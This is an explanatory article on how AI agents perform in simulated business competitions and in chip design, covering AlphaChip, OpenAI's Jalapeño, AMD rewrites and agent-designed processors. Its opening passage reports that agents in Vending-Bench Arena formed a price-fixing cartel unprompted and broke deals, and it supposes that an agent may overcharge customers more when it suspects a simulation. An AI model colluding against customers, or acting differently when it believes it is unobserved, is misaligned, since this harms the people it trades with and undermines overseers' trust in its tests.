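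Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run vending machines in the same place and can email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated busy San Francisco street, using pseudonyms in their messages. Once they learned they were rivals, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

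Andon Labs had seen something similar in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices for standard drinks and snacks. The agents had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Agreeing on prices is an obvious way to do that, even though nobody had told them to form a cartel.

Price-fixing agreements break down because each member can make more money by undercutting the others. Suppose three vending machines sell the same drink, which costs their owners $1 a can. If all three charge $2.50 and sell 20 cans a day, each makes $30. If one drops its price to $2.25 and attracts 45 of the 60 customers, it makes about $56 and the other two make about $11 each. Cartel members who can't go to court over a broken promise have to rely on punishing whoever cheats.

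The cheating was good for customers, but it may not continue, because agents that think further ahead may see that undercutting rivals leads to a price war. Economists at the University of Bologna showed in 2020 that much simpler pricing programs, which could not exchange messages, learned in simulations to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish rivals that cut theirs. Language models can also negotiate, which should make agreement easier.

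If companies' AI agents reliably kept prices high together, the companies would have market power even if none of them was very large, and they could keep the gains from better management. In the vending tests, agents tried to do this without being told to, but the tests don't show that they could sustain it in a real market. A cartel of three machines on one street is easy to organise, and an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may be more willing to overcharge customers.

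### Comparisons with human managers

The Princeton researchers compared their agents with a rule, not with people, and the $63,000 for a good vending operator is a calculation that nobody has tested by playing. In 2025, Andon Labs had one person, a newcomer, play the original Vending-Bench. After about five hours, the player had turned the initial $500 into roughly $840, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200. One newcomer is a very weak benchmark, but the result suggests that people would also find $63,000 hard to reach.

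In the best-known contest between AI and human managers, held in 2024, researchers from Cambridge's business school had 344 people run a car company in a simulation of the American car industry. Most of the players were students, and some were senior executives at a South Asian bank. The researchers then gave the same job to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It designed cars to suit the market, kept costs under control and did better than the best human players on most measures, including profit.

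However, the simulation's virtual board of directors dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the best students. The model had tuned the company closely to current conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a pandemic-like collapse in demand. The bankers tended to make the same mistake. The most successful students grew more cautiously and kept enough in reserve to change course.

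## How AI models have improved production chips

Much of chip design gives quicker and clearer feedback than management does. After an engineer or an AI model changes a circuit, EDA software can show within hours or days whether it still works and whether it is smaller or faster. It can take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision, and even then other causes may explain the result. AI should therefore outdo people more easily at designing circuits than at running shops. Even so, engineers have argued for years about the first famous result in AI chip design.

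### AlphaChip and its critics

In 2020 Google began using AI to lay out parts of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres. A chip has dozens of blocks, and each block contains large components, mostly memories, called macros, and a great many small logic gates called standard cells. The AI system, later named AlphaChip, does one step of the layout, which is deciding where the macros go. Their positions largely determine how long the wires will be, and longer wires delay signals and use more power.

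Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, explained the method in the journal *Nature*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. AlphaChip puts the macros on a grid one at a time. After the last one, a simpler program places clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Only then does AlphaChip receive its score:

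score = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density)

Congestion measures how many wires have to pass through the same area, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. EDA software can take 72 hours to evaluate a layout properly, so a quick score lets AlphaChip practise on far more layouts. But the score leaves out timing, which is whether signals arrive before the next clock tick.

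The AlphaChip paper's main claim was that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" on all key measures to those that human experts needed months to produce. Its results for five TPU blocks are more mixed. AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst timing error than the human layouts on all five blocks, but a larger total timing error on three. They used between 12% less and 2% more power.

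In the best-known critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), chip-design researcher Igor Markov objected that the six hours left out the 48 hours AlphaChip had spent training on other blocks. Google had also kept its TPU blocks private and had not said how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. Markov drew on two separate tests in which AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

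Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran one of the two tests. They rebuilt the missing parts of Google's method and ran it on public chip designs. A second team at Google ran the other test.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean of Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not run Google's method properly. They said the team had skipped the training on other blocks, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped some runs too early, and tested on older manufacturing technology. They added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had not disclosed that he had co-written the second Google team's paper. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in September 2024, leaving the original paper in place.

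The San Diego team then repeated its tests with most of these objections in mind. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, it started from the trained version of AlphaChip that Google had released, doubled the recommended training time and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing still got a better score in most cases, although AlphaChip often did better on total timing error. On the larger designs, human experts usually beat AlphaChip on the final measures. AlphaChip also needed far more computation. For one four-core processor, it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and less than three for a commercial tool.

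Cheng and colleagues also found that among good layouts, AlphaChip's score was almost unrelated to timing in the finished design. Its rank correlation with the worst timing error was 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A stronger learning system wouldn't fix this, because it would only get better at optimizing the same flawed score.

The best evidence for Google's side is that its chip engineers kept using AlphaChip. They used 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. According to The Decoder, the wires in these layouts were 3.2% shorter than in the human versions for the v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium. Google spends billions on TPUs and would have little reason to put poor layouts in them to protect a paper. But even if AlphaChip beat Google's own engineers, cheaper software might have done as well. Goldie and colleagues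 report that in a blind study inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the details. Outsiders can't settle the matter until they can test the TPU blocks themselves.

### Jalapeño

Richard Ho, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, now leads OpenAI's hardware team. Its first chip, Jalapeño, is designed for inference, which means running finished AI models for users, and not for training new ones. OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

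AlphaChip rearranged components that people had already designed, whereas on Jalapeño, AI models changed the components by rewriting their RTL. OpenAI started in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small model that is very weak by current standards. The team estimates that the models' changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies the same operation to many numbers at once, and by about 10% in the matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication.

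These circuits work in the manufactured chips, but that doesn't confirm the size of the savings, because nobody built a Jalapeño without them for comparison. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in August OpenAI put the saving in the vector unit at 8%. This figure counts only standard cells, which may explain why it differs from the earlier one.

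Gains on individual circuits were sometimes much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports improvements over human baselines of 56% for a multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and sums short lists of numbers, and 10% for one that keeps a running total. OpenAI hasn't explained how these figures combine power, performance and area. The baselines also seem to have been the team's initial versions. Engineers would have improved those too with a few more months, so the 56% probably exaggerates the gap between the model and a good engineer.

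### How to shrink a multiplier

Running a language model is mostly multiplying numbers and adding up the results. An AI chip therefore contains thousands of copies of a few arithmetic circuits, and an improvement to one circuit's design applies to every copy.

A multiplier works much like long multiplication, but in binary. To multiply 5 by 3, or 101 by 11, it makes a copy of 101 for each 1 in the second number, shifts each copy to the correct place, and adds them: 101 + 1010 = 1111, which is 15. AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent and some significant digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has eight significant binary digits. To multiply two BF16 numbers, the circuit adds their exponents, produces eight rows from their significant digits, adds the rows, and then shifts and rounds the result.

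Adding the rows takes the most time. Ordinary addition is slow because a carry may have to travel the whole length of the number, as in 999 + 1, so multipliers use it only for the last two rows. They get down to two rows with full adders, small circuits that each take three bits from the same column and produce a sum bit and a carry bit. A line of full adders turns three rows into two without waiting for any carry to travel. Repeating the step reduces eight rows to six, then four, three and two.

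If all this takes longer than one clock tick, the designers split it into two stages, with registers in between to hold the half-finished result until the next tick. Splitting a BF16 multiplier just before the final addition means storing two rows of up to 16 bits, plus the exponent and sign. That takes roughly 40 registers, which are large compared with simple gates.

The model redesigned one of Jalapeño's multipliers to finish in one clock cycle instead of two, using about 15% less cell area. OpenAI hasn't published the circuit, but it has described the models' general methods. They tried different logic for the same arithmetic, moved work between stages, and found places where operations could share hardware or store less between steps. A one-cycle multiplier needs no registers to hold results between cycles, which probably accounts for some of the saving. Getting all the logic to finish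 in time is harder, because faster logic usually takes up more space. In a separate redesign, the model shrank an adder by about 15% and kept it at two cycles.

The new circuit must give the same answers as the old one, and engineers can prove this with EDA software called an equivalence checker. The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and compares each pair of output bits with a gate that produces a 1 if they differ. It then tries to prove that no input can produce a 1. If the circuits don't match, it returns an input that shows the difference. There are only about 4.3 billion pairs of BF16 numbers, so a computer could try them all, but longer numbers require a proof. If the redesign also changes the number of ticks, as this one did, the checker must compare the new answer after one tick with the old answer after two. Engineers must also adjust the surrounding circuits, which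 were designed to receive the result a tick later.

An equivalence proof shows only that a new circuit behaves like the original, so any mistake in the original carries over. But it makes bad suggestions nearly harmless. If a model proposes a hundred circuits and 99 are wrong, the software rejects those and the engineers keep the good one. Luna, the agent running Andon Market, had no such check when it chose what to stock.

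Measuring the improvement is less certain than proving equivalence. OpenAI measured the multiplier's 15% improvement after synthesis, the step in which EDA software turns RTL into gates. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI in chip design, warns that a circuit that looks better after synthesis often turns out no better once the software has placed the gates and connected the wires, and finding out can take days.

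### Working with AMD and Synopsys

The strongest evidence of ability comes from work on chips by AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI. Jalapeño was a new design, so it unsurprisingly had room for improvement, but AMD's engineers have refined their GPUs over many generations. OpenAI reports that its model improved the power, performance and area of AMD's flagship GPU designs by up to 14% compared with heavily optimised versions. The model rewrote RTL for circuits that calculate, control operations or move data, and ran Synopsys tools to check that each rewrite preserved the block's behaviour.

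OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the normal pace. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has already sent for manufacture and added others to the files for future chips. It also verified single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU (the general-purpose processor in a computer or server).

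The "up to 14%" figure is the best result, and OpenAI hasn't published the average. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model. Still, AMD's decision to use the circuits is better evidence than the percentage, because AMD would be taking a serious risk if it sent unchecked circuits to be manufactured.

AMD profits from the improved chips by selling them, and OpenAI was able to help without becoming a chip company. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys announced plans for GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to use Synopsys's EDA tools as an expert would. According to Huxiu, the two companies will share the revenue and plan to sell the model, computing power and tool licences as a package. Any chip designer that could afford the package would then have much the same skill available.

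### Tests on two small processors

OpenAI used two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, to compare successive models. Both are simple 32-bit designs for small devices. PicoRV32 is meant for reprogrammable chips, and Ibex is part of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

In the first task, the model received a core's RTL and had to make the core execute more instructions per second. A change that lets an instruction finish in fewer ticks may also make each tick longer. The researchers tested every design in simulation and gave a zero to any that failed or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. For the rest, they multiplied the average number of instructions per tick, measured on programs the model hadn't seen, by an estimate of the maximum clock speed. The fastest design found for each core set the top of the scale, at 1.0.

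OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on average on both the PicoRV32 and Ibex cores when each run had a budget of about 112,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores.

In the second task, the models received written requirements and templates for connecting the core to the rest of the system, but no existing design. All five models scored higher on this task than when improving the original design. The task is close to having an agent design a whole processor, which other groups have tried on a larger scale.

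Starting from nothing was easier, but the written requirements let the models leave out things the originals had, such as performance counters and some instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that this could explain part of the difference, and that a tighter area limit and timing checks after layout would make the test more realistic.

The area limit is so loose that the test is weak evidence about production chips. The designer of PicoRV32 prioritized small size over speed, and it takes about four clock ticks per instruction. Processors that overlap instructions, as most have done for decades, can get close to one. With 16 times the space, a model could therefore make PicoRV32 several times faster using textbook methods. The scale is also a problem, because a score of 1.0 means only that no other run did better. The tests show that newer models are better at this kind of work, but not how they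 compare with engineers.

### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI (2026) and its partner Broadcom announced the Jalapeño chip in June. They said it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believed was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its type. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* put the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years.

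That comparison isn't quite fair. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on the team's conference talk, measures the nine months from the first RTL to tape-out. The architecture dates from late 2024. Shan and colleagues write that the project started in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and reached tape-out about 16 months later, in November 2025.

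| Starting point | Time to tape-out in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| First hiring, mid-2024 | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | About a year |
| First RTL, about February 2025 | About nine months |

Sixteen months is still fast, especially for a team that didn't exist at the start. Jalapeño's nine months is also impressive for the stages it covered. Experts cited by Huxiu say that writing and verifying the RTL of a complex chip takes 12 to 14 months, and Jalapeño's nine months also included the layout.

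But work on the chip continued after tape-out. A revised version with roughly 25% better performance per watt was already being manufactured by August 2026. OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production late in 2027. Getting from first hiring to large-scale use will therefore take more than three years, most of it after tape-out.

It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore designs and shortened the cycle of measuring, checking and revising, so the team could make major changes until the day it froze the RTL. But people chose the architecture, and Broadcom did much of the work of turning it into a chip that TSMC could manufacture. Broadcom also supplied the networking technology, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Futurum Group's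 *Jalapeño in Nine Months* attributes much of the speed to Broadcom's decade of experience with packaging and custom chips.

OpenAI also benefited from spending heavily, hiring experienced people and not having to support software written for older chips. The AI available for most of those nine months was far weaker than today's. My best guess is that AI saved a few months, but no comparable team did the same job without it, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger.

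### What the savings mean for a whole chip

A 10% saving in one block is a much smaller saving for the chip. The rest of the chip includes memory, connections between blocks and links to other chips. OpenAI hasn't said how much of Jalapeño the improved units occupy, so suppose that the standard cells of the matrix unit take up 25% of the chip and those of the vector unit 10%. The saving would be:

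0.25 × 10% + 0.10 × 13% = 3.8% of the chip's area

Designers can use this space for more arithmetic units. The two units originally took up 35% of the chip and now need 31.2%, so filling the 35% again would provide about 12% more arithmetic. This would speed up processing a user's prompt, which is limited by arithmetic, but usually not generating the answer, which is usually limited by memory. The extra units would also use power, which is often the scarcest resource in data centres.

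Even if AMD's gains averaged 7%, half the maximum, and came entirely as lower power, applying them to blocks that use half the chip's power would cut its total power by only 3.5%.

A new generation of chips brings far larger gains. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, GB200, citing figures from Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia changed the memory, the manufacturing process, the architecture and the software at the same time.

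| Change | Reported gain | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AI redesigns in Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less cell area | One unit |
| AI redesigns in Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less cell area | One unit |
| AI rewrites of AMD's GPU designs | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | The best result |
| Jalapeño's first revision | About 25% more work per watt | The whole chip |
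| Nvidia's GB200 to Vera Rubin | 5.4 times as much work per megawatt | The whole system |

AI would have to improve an entire chip by 14% about 13 times in a row to match that last step, since 1.14^13 is about 5.5. A new manufacturing process alone may be a better comparison. TSMC expects chips made on its 2-nanometre process to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power than those made on the previous one. A 14% gain across a whole chip would be about as valuable, without needing a new factory. So far, AI has achieved gains of that size only in parts of a chip.

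Jalapeño's overall results are much better than its circuit savings could explain. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in tests on three publicly available models. Jalapeño has newer memory than those systems and an architecture that moves data less. Rubin has the same type of memory as Jalapeño, so it is a fairer comparison. Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño ahead of Rubin per megawatt and about equal per dollar, using OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño and a fairly easy test. They watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run their full set of benchmarks.

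AI has probably contributed more to Jalapeño since tape-out than before it. A chip needs kernels, the low-level programs that specify how it carries out each operation. Experts normally write the important ones by hand, and can improve them without waiting for a foundry. For selected parts of one language model, kernels written by OpenAI's AI ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. With AI help, the team also got three models it hadn't originally planned to support running well within two months.

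## Processors designed from start to finish by AI agents

AI models improved circuits inside Jalapeño and AMD's GPUs, but people had planned those chips. Several startups and researchers have now given agents nearly the whole job, from a written specification to a finished design. The best-known results of 2026 are VerCore, by the startup Verkor, and Redwood and Frostbite, by the startup Architect Labs. None of the three has been manufactured. Redwood comes closest because it runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a file.

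| Design | Who set the goal | What its makers compared it with | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QiMeng-CPU-v1 (2021) | Researchers, who supplied examples of correct behaviour | Intel's 80486SX | Yes |
| VerCore (2026) | Verkor's engineers, in 219 words | Intel's Celeron SU2300 | No |
| Redwood (2026) | Two human architects | Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano | No, but it runs on an FPGA |
| Frostbite (2026) | The company's team, which chose the programs to optimise for | An unnamed processor core | No |

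QiMeng-CPU-v1, also called Enlightenment-1, is the oldest design in the table and the only one made into a physical chip. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent it for manufacture in 2021. It follows RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor can execute. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *QiMeng* that they designed it without a language model. Their program started with a random circuit and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Where the circuit was wrong, the program split the faulty part into two versions, one for when a particular input bit is 0 and one for when it is 1, and tested again. Each split made the circuit larger and more accurate.

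The design took less than five hours, while a human design with the same behaviour took about 5,000 hours of work, according to *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023). The chip runs Linux and is about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, which came out in 1991. But it needs far more transistors, because it has about 4 million gates and a simple gate takes about four transistors, while the whole 486 had about a million. Its successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, was also designed without a language model and matches a widely used Arm phone processor of the 2010s on one benchmark.

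### VerCore

Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, is a program that divides a project among ordinary language models, gives them tools and stores what they learn. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that the agent took 12 hours to get from the 219-word specification to the layout. The specification called for a simple RISC-V core that ran at 1.6 GHz and averaged at most 1.5 clock ticks per instruction. It also required a five-stage pipeline, in which the processor does the arithmetic for one instruction while it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. The engineers supplied the RISC-V manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor and so provides correct results to check a design against.

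The agent wrote a design proposal, and a second agent checked it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. The first agent then wrote the RTL for each module and tests that the module had to pass. After assembling the modules, it ran the same programs on VerCore and Spike and compared the results.

In one test, the third value that VerCore stored was wrong. Spike's result was 3224 (in hexadecimal) in register 2, but VerCore had put 300c in register 5. The agent converted the simulation record into a table, wrote Python code to search it, and traced the error to a jump instruction. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump, as pipelines do, but failed to cancel it. The agent proposed a fix and ran the tests again.

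Once the programs ran correctly, the agent used layout software to find the signals that arrived too late, and rewrote the RTL to speed them up. It also had to decide how many clock ticks the processor would lose whenever a program branches. Losing only one meant fitting more logic into that tick, which could force a slower clock. The agent laid out both versions and found that any slowdown from the one-tick version was acceptable. VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, about 8% short of the target.

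VerCore's score on CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, is similar to that of the Celeron SU2300, a laptop chip that Krishna and colleagues date to 2011. The comparison overstates VerCore's general performance, because CoreMark hardly tests memory. VerCore's design omits caches (the fast memories that keep a processor supplied with data) and circuits for division and floating-point arithmetic. The Celeron has all of these, so a laptop built around VerCore would be far slower than a 2011 laptop at most tasks.

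Nobody could manufacture this layout as it stands, either, because the agent used ASAP7, an academic model of 7-nanometre technology that no foundry offers. To make the chip, Verkor would have to redo the layout using a real foundry's rules.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* says the design took "many tens of billions of tokens". Krishna and colleagues use that phrase in their paper for the amount of work Design Conductor must be able to handle, and they don't give VerCore's exact total. A core like this needs far fewer tokens. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used Anthropic's public Claude Sonnet model to design a similar core that reached 1.55 GHz on the same academic technology. Four runs took just over two and a half hours and used $9.80 worth of tokens, which at Sonnet's prices means tens of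 millions at most. Hsu's core is somewhat simpler, since its basic RISC-V instructions don't include multiplication.

Simple RISC-V cores are also a common student exercise, and many are available online, so the language models had probably seen some in training. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious", but their later work answers it better. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an updated agent spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, an accelerator for a method Google had publicised six weeks earlier for compressing a language model's working memory. The agent had the mathematical papers and a software version to check against, but the team knew of no existing circuit it could have copied. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units, fits on a large FPGA at 125 MHz, and cost 12 times as much in tokens as VerCore.

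Krishna and colleagues concluded from VerCore that experienced human architects would remain critical. When one version was too slow, the agent started rebuilding the pipeline instead of looking for a simpler cause. It once reasoned that a circuit described in fewer lines of dependent code would be faster, as if the code ran line by line like software. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using timing reports, but it had more trouble with vague instructions. Without the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, it sometimes produced a significantly slower processor, so the 219 words it was given contained a good deal of expertise.

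Verkor's researchers estimate that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten human experts, according to Tom's Hardware, which adds that the computing required grows faster than the complexity of the design. The company nevertheless predicts that teams using its agent will be able to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Verkor sells this technology, and nobody has yet used it to tape out such a chip in that time.

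Academic work has also needed human guidance. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested the RTL, but a person set the goals, suggested techniques such as starting several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop.

### Redwood

Redwood is closer to a commercial product. It is an accelerator for running AI models on robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Architect Labs has raised $24 million to let any company design its own chips, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*.

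Two people wrote Redwood's specification. Architect Labs says its AI system then produced all of the RTL, tests, proofs, drivers and low-level software in under two weeks. That time doesn't seem to include writing the specification, in which the architects decide what the chip should be good at. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, the system could also check a changed specification and have new hardware running on the FPGA within 48 hours. On a conventional project, a late change to the specification can add months to the schedule.

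A small version of Redwood runs language models with several billion parameters on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz. This is good evidence that the logic works, because a chip with serious errors would be unlikely to produce sensible text. It is much weaker evidence about speed or energy use. An FPGA's adjustable circuits are slower and use more energy than fixed ones, so the company had to estimate how a manufactured Redwood would perform.

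The company projected that on Samsung's 8-nanometre process, Redwood would do 1.75 times as much work per second as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano while using a little over half the power, or about 3.4 times as much work per watt. The Jetson figures were measured, but the Redwood figures come from a model calibrated on the FPGA. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The projected speed depends heavily on the memory the company assumes.

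In the same week, Nvidia announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027 (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). It will offer twice the performance of the current, improved Jetson, or the same performance on 40% less power, which is about 1.7 times as much work per watt. Redwood would probably still be more efficient than the successor if its projection held, but it would no longer be faster. Architect Labs is working towards manufacturing Redwood at TSMC.

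### Frostbite

People chose the general type of chip for VerCore and Redwood. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Architect Labs let its agents make this choice for Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. The team picked the programs the processor had to run well and the criteria for judging it. The agents read research papers, modeled several options and settled on a processor for interaction nets.

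An ordinary program is a list of instructions, and a fast processor has to work out which of them depend on each other while running it. Interaction nets, introduced in 1990, represent a program as a graph of connected nodes. The program runs by replacing pairs of connected nodes with new ones until only the result remains. To calculate (1 + 2) × (3 + 4), for example, the processor can work out both sums at once, but the multiplication has to wait for them. Pairs that are ready for replacement never share a node, so the processor can replace them in any order, or all at the same time, and get the same answer.

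Architect Labs illustrates this with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none can attack another. A typical program tries one board at a time. As an interaction net, the search consists of 3,183 small operations, and the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence is 262 steps. On average, about 12 operations (3,183 / 262) are ready at each step. Extra hardware can't shorten the chain, so even a processor with a thousand units would need 262 steps.

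Frostbite has 16 identical units called tiles, each with its own small memory. Every value in an interaction net has exactly one use, so the tiles don't have to use space and power to keep shared copies of data consistent, as other multicore processors do.

The company compared a cluster of four tiles with a conventional core of similar size on 25 programs. Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt on average. The agents had used ten of these programs to tune the design, and on those the gain was 6.02 times. On the 15 that the company held back until the end, it was 3.83 times. (These are geometric means, so the overall figure is the 25th root of 6.02^10 × 3.83^15.)

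One would expect such a gap from tuning. The agents tested 58 changes and kept the 37 that helped, and some of those will have suited quirks of the ten programs. The ten may also have been better suited to interaction nets from the start. Either way, 3.83 is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on a new program, although the results vary widely. The gain was 23.12 times for a convolution, an operation common in image processing, but only 1.15 times for a recursive calculation of Fibonacci numbers. Without the convolution, the other 14 programs average about 3.4.

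The choice of core for the comparison matters even more. The conventional core executes instructions in order, as small, cheap processors do, while the processors in laptops and servers rearrange them to save time. Architect Labs says it can't name the core for legal reasons, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. It plans to test Frostbite against larger processors. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Agenten entwerfen eine CPU-Architektur für Interaktionsnetze* considers a special-purpose chip for highly parallel tasks the most plausible outcome, because a general-purpose processor with new instructions would also need a mature software ecosystem. Architect Labs has a layout for a simulated 7-nanometre process but no date for manufacture.

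The agents' choice was less original than "from scratch" suggests. The British startup Tendrils Compute is also designing a processor around interaction nets, according to its investor F4 Fund. Tendrils also develops the language in which Frostbite's programs are written. Architect Labs says no human specified Frostbite's "work stealing", in which an idle tile takes jobs from a busy neighbour, but programmers have used that technique since the 1990s, and agents that read research papers could easily have come across it.

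Still, choosing an unusual idea and turning it into a complete layout is much harder than copying a textbook core. The agents' early judgement was poor, and the company deleted their original 141-page plan because many of its numbers were physically unrealistic. The agents improved by repeatedly comparing their fast software model of the chip with the actual circuits. The model's power estimates were initially off by up to almost 250%, but these comparisons brought them within 5%.

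### Why verification decides what can be sold

Verkor estimates that a set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, so a serious error found after tape-out can be very expensive. A buyer therefore needs good evidence that a design is correct, and the speed at which an agent produced it is not evidence of that.

Verification often takes more than half of a conventional chip's budget, and verification and timing were also the most expensive parts of Design Conductor's work. Even so, Verkor had too few servers to test VerTQ thoroughly. The agent could simulate all 36 layers of a small language model only on a 64-token text, while real uses may involve tens of thousands of tokens.

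Architect Labs says that tests covered more than 95% of every block in Redwood and that the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs. Coverage measures how much of the code and how many of the planned situations the tests have exercised. A test can exercise a circuit without detecting a wrong output, and coverage doesn't account for situations the planners forgot. The same AI system wrote Redwood's circuits and tests, so if it misread the specification, it might have made the same mistake in both.

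*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent-designed circuit for multiplying matrices that matched the reference answers exactly, both as RTL and as a finished layout. But the circuit works only if the rest of the chip loads each block of numbers in exactly eight ticks. The tests always loaded them that way, so the circuit passed every check even though it could give wrong answers in a chip that loads the numbers differently.

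AI can also greatly reduce the labor needed for testing. Engineers typically need 40 to 100 hours to build a test environment for a moderately complex connection between parts of a chip, according to *Inference-Time Scaling in Agentic Hardware Verification Workflows* (2026). In that study, AI-written environments exposed hidden bugs in two of the four reference designs. More testing of this kind would catch more errors, but it can't cover every case.

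A mathematical proof can show that a processor's design meets its specification. The equivalence checks that made OpenAI's circuit rewrites safe compared each new circuit with the original, but a new processor has no original, so its designers need a precise specification to compare it with. They can write one in Lean, a language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. An agent's confident tone or clever-looking argument has no effect on the result, which matters when agents write far more than people can read. Frostbite's agents wrote its specification in the company's own language, which translates into Lean, and the formal checks of its 31 hardware blocks run to more than 800,000 lines.

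*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one person's use of this method. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, using consumer AI subscriptions, Hickey directed a group of agents that designed a small RISC-V processor and its software. Hickey wrote no RTL and reviewed no proofs. In August 2026 the design went to Tiny Tapeout, a service that combines many small designs on one chip so that their makers can share the cost.

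The proofs covered only part of that chip. In the version first submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit registers (about 32%) came from designs that Lean had checked, and the rest came from ordinary RTL written by agents. Lean also couldn't check every step from the proved design to the layout, so Hickey relied on equivalence checkers for some steps. Hickey specializes in formal proof, and an engineer without that background would probably have struggled to direct the work.

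A proof can't show that the specification describes what its owner wanted. For VerCore, the RISC-V standard and Spike defined most of the correct behaviour. Frostbite has new instructions and no such reference, and its agents wrote both the specification and the circuits. If they misunderstood what a program needed, they could prove that the processor matches a specification that is itself wrong. Proofs about logic also don't show how much power a chip will use or whether the factory will make it correctly.

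People therefore still have to decide what the chip should do and check carefully that the specification matches. Krishna and colleagues found that this review had become the main bottleneck for Design Conductor. The only remedy they have found is to have engineers think through the power, performance and area limits before the agent starts.

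## What cheap chip design would do to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML

If agents got past these limits and expert chip design became nearly free, design engineers would be hurt most directly. Huxiu puts the industry's spending on design staff at more than $80 billion a year, which is less than the gross profit (revenue minus the cost of producing the goods) that Nvidia alone made in its latest quarter. The savings on wages would therefore matter less than the effect on the profits of the companies that sell and make chips.

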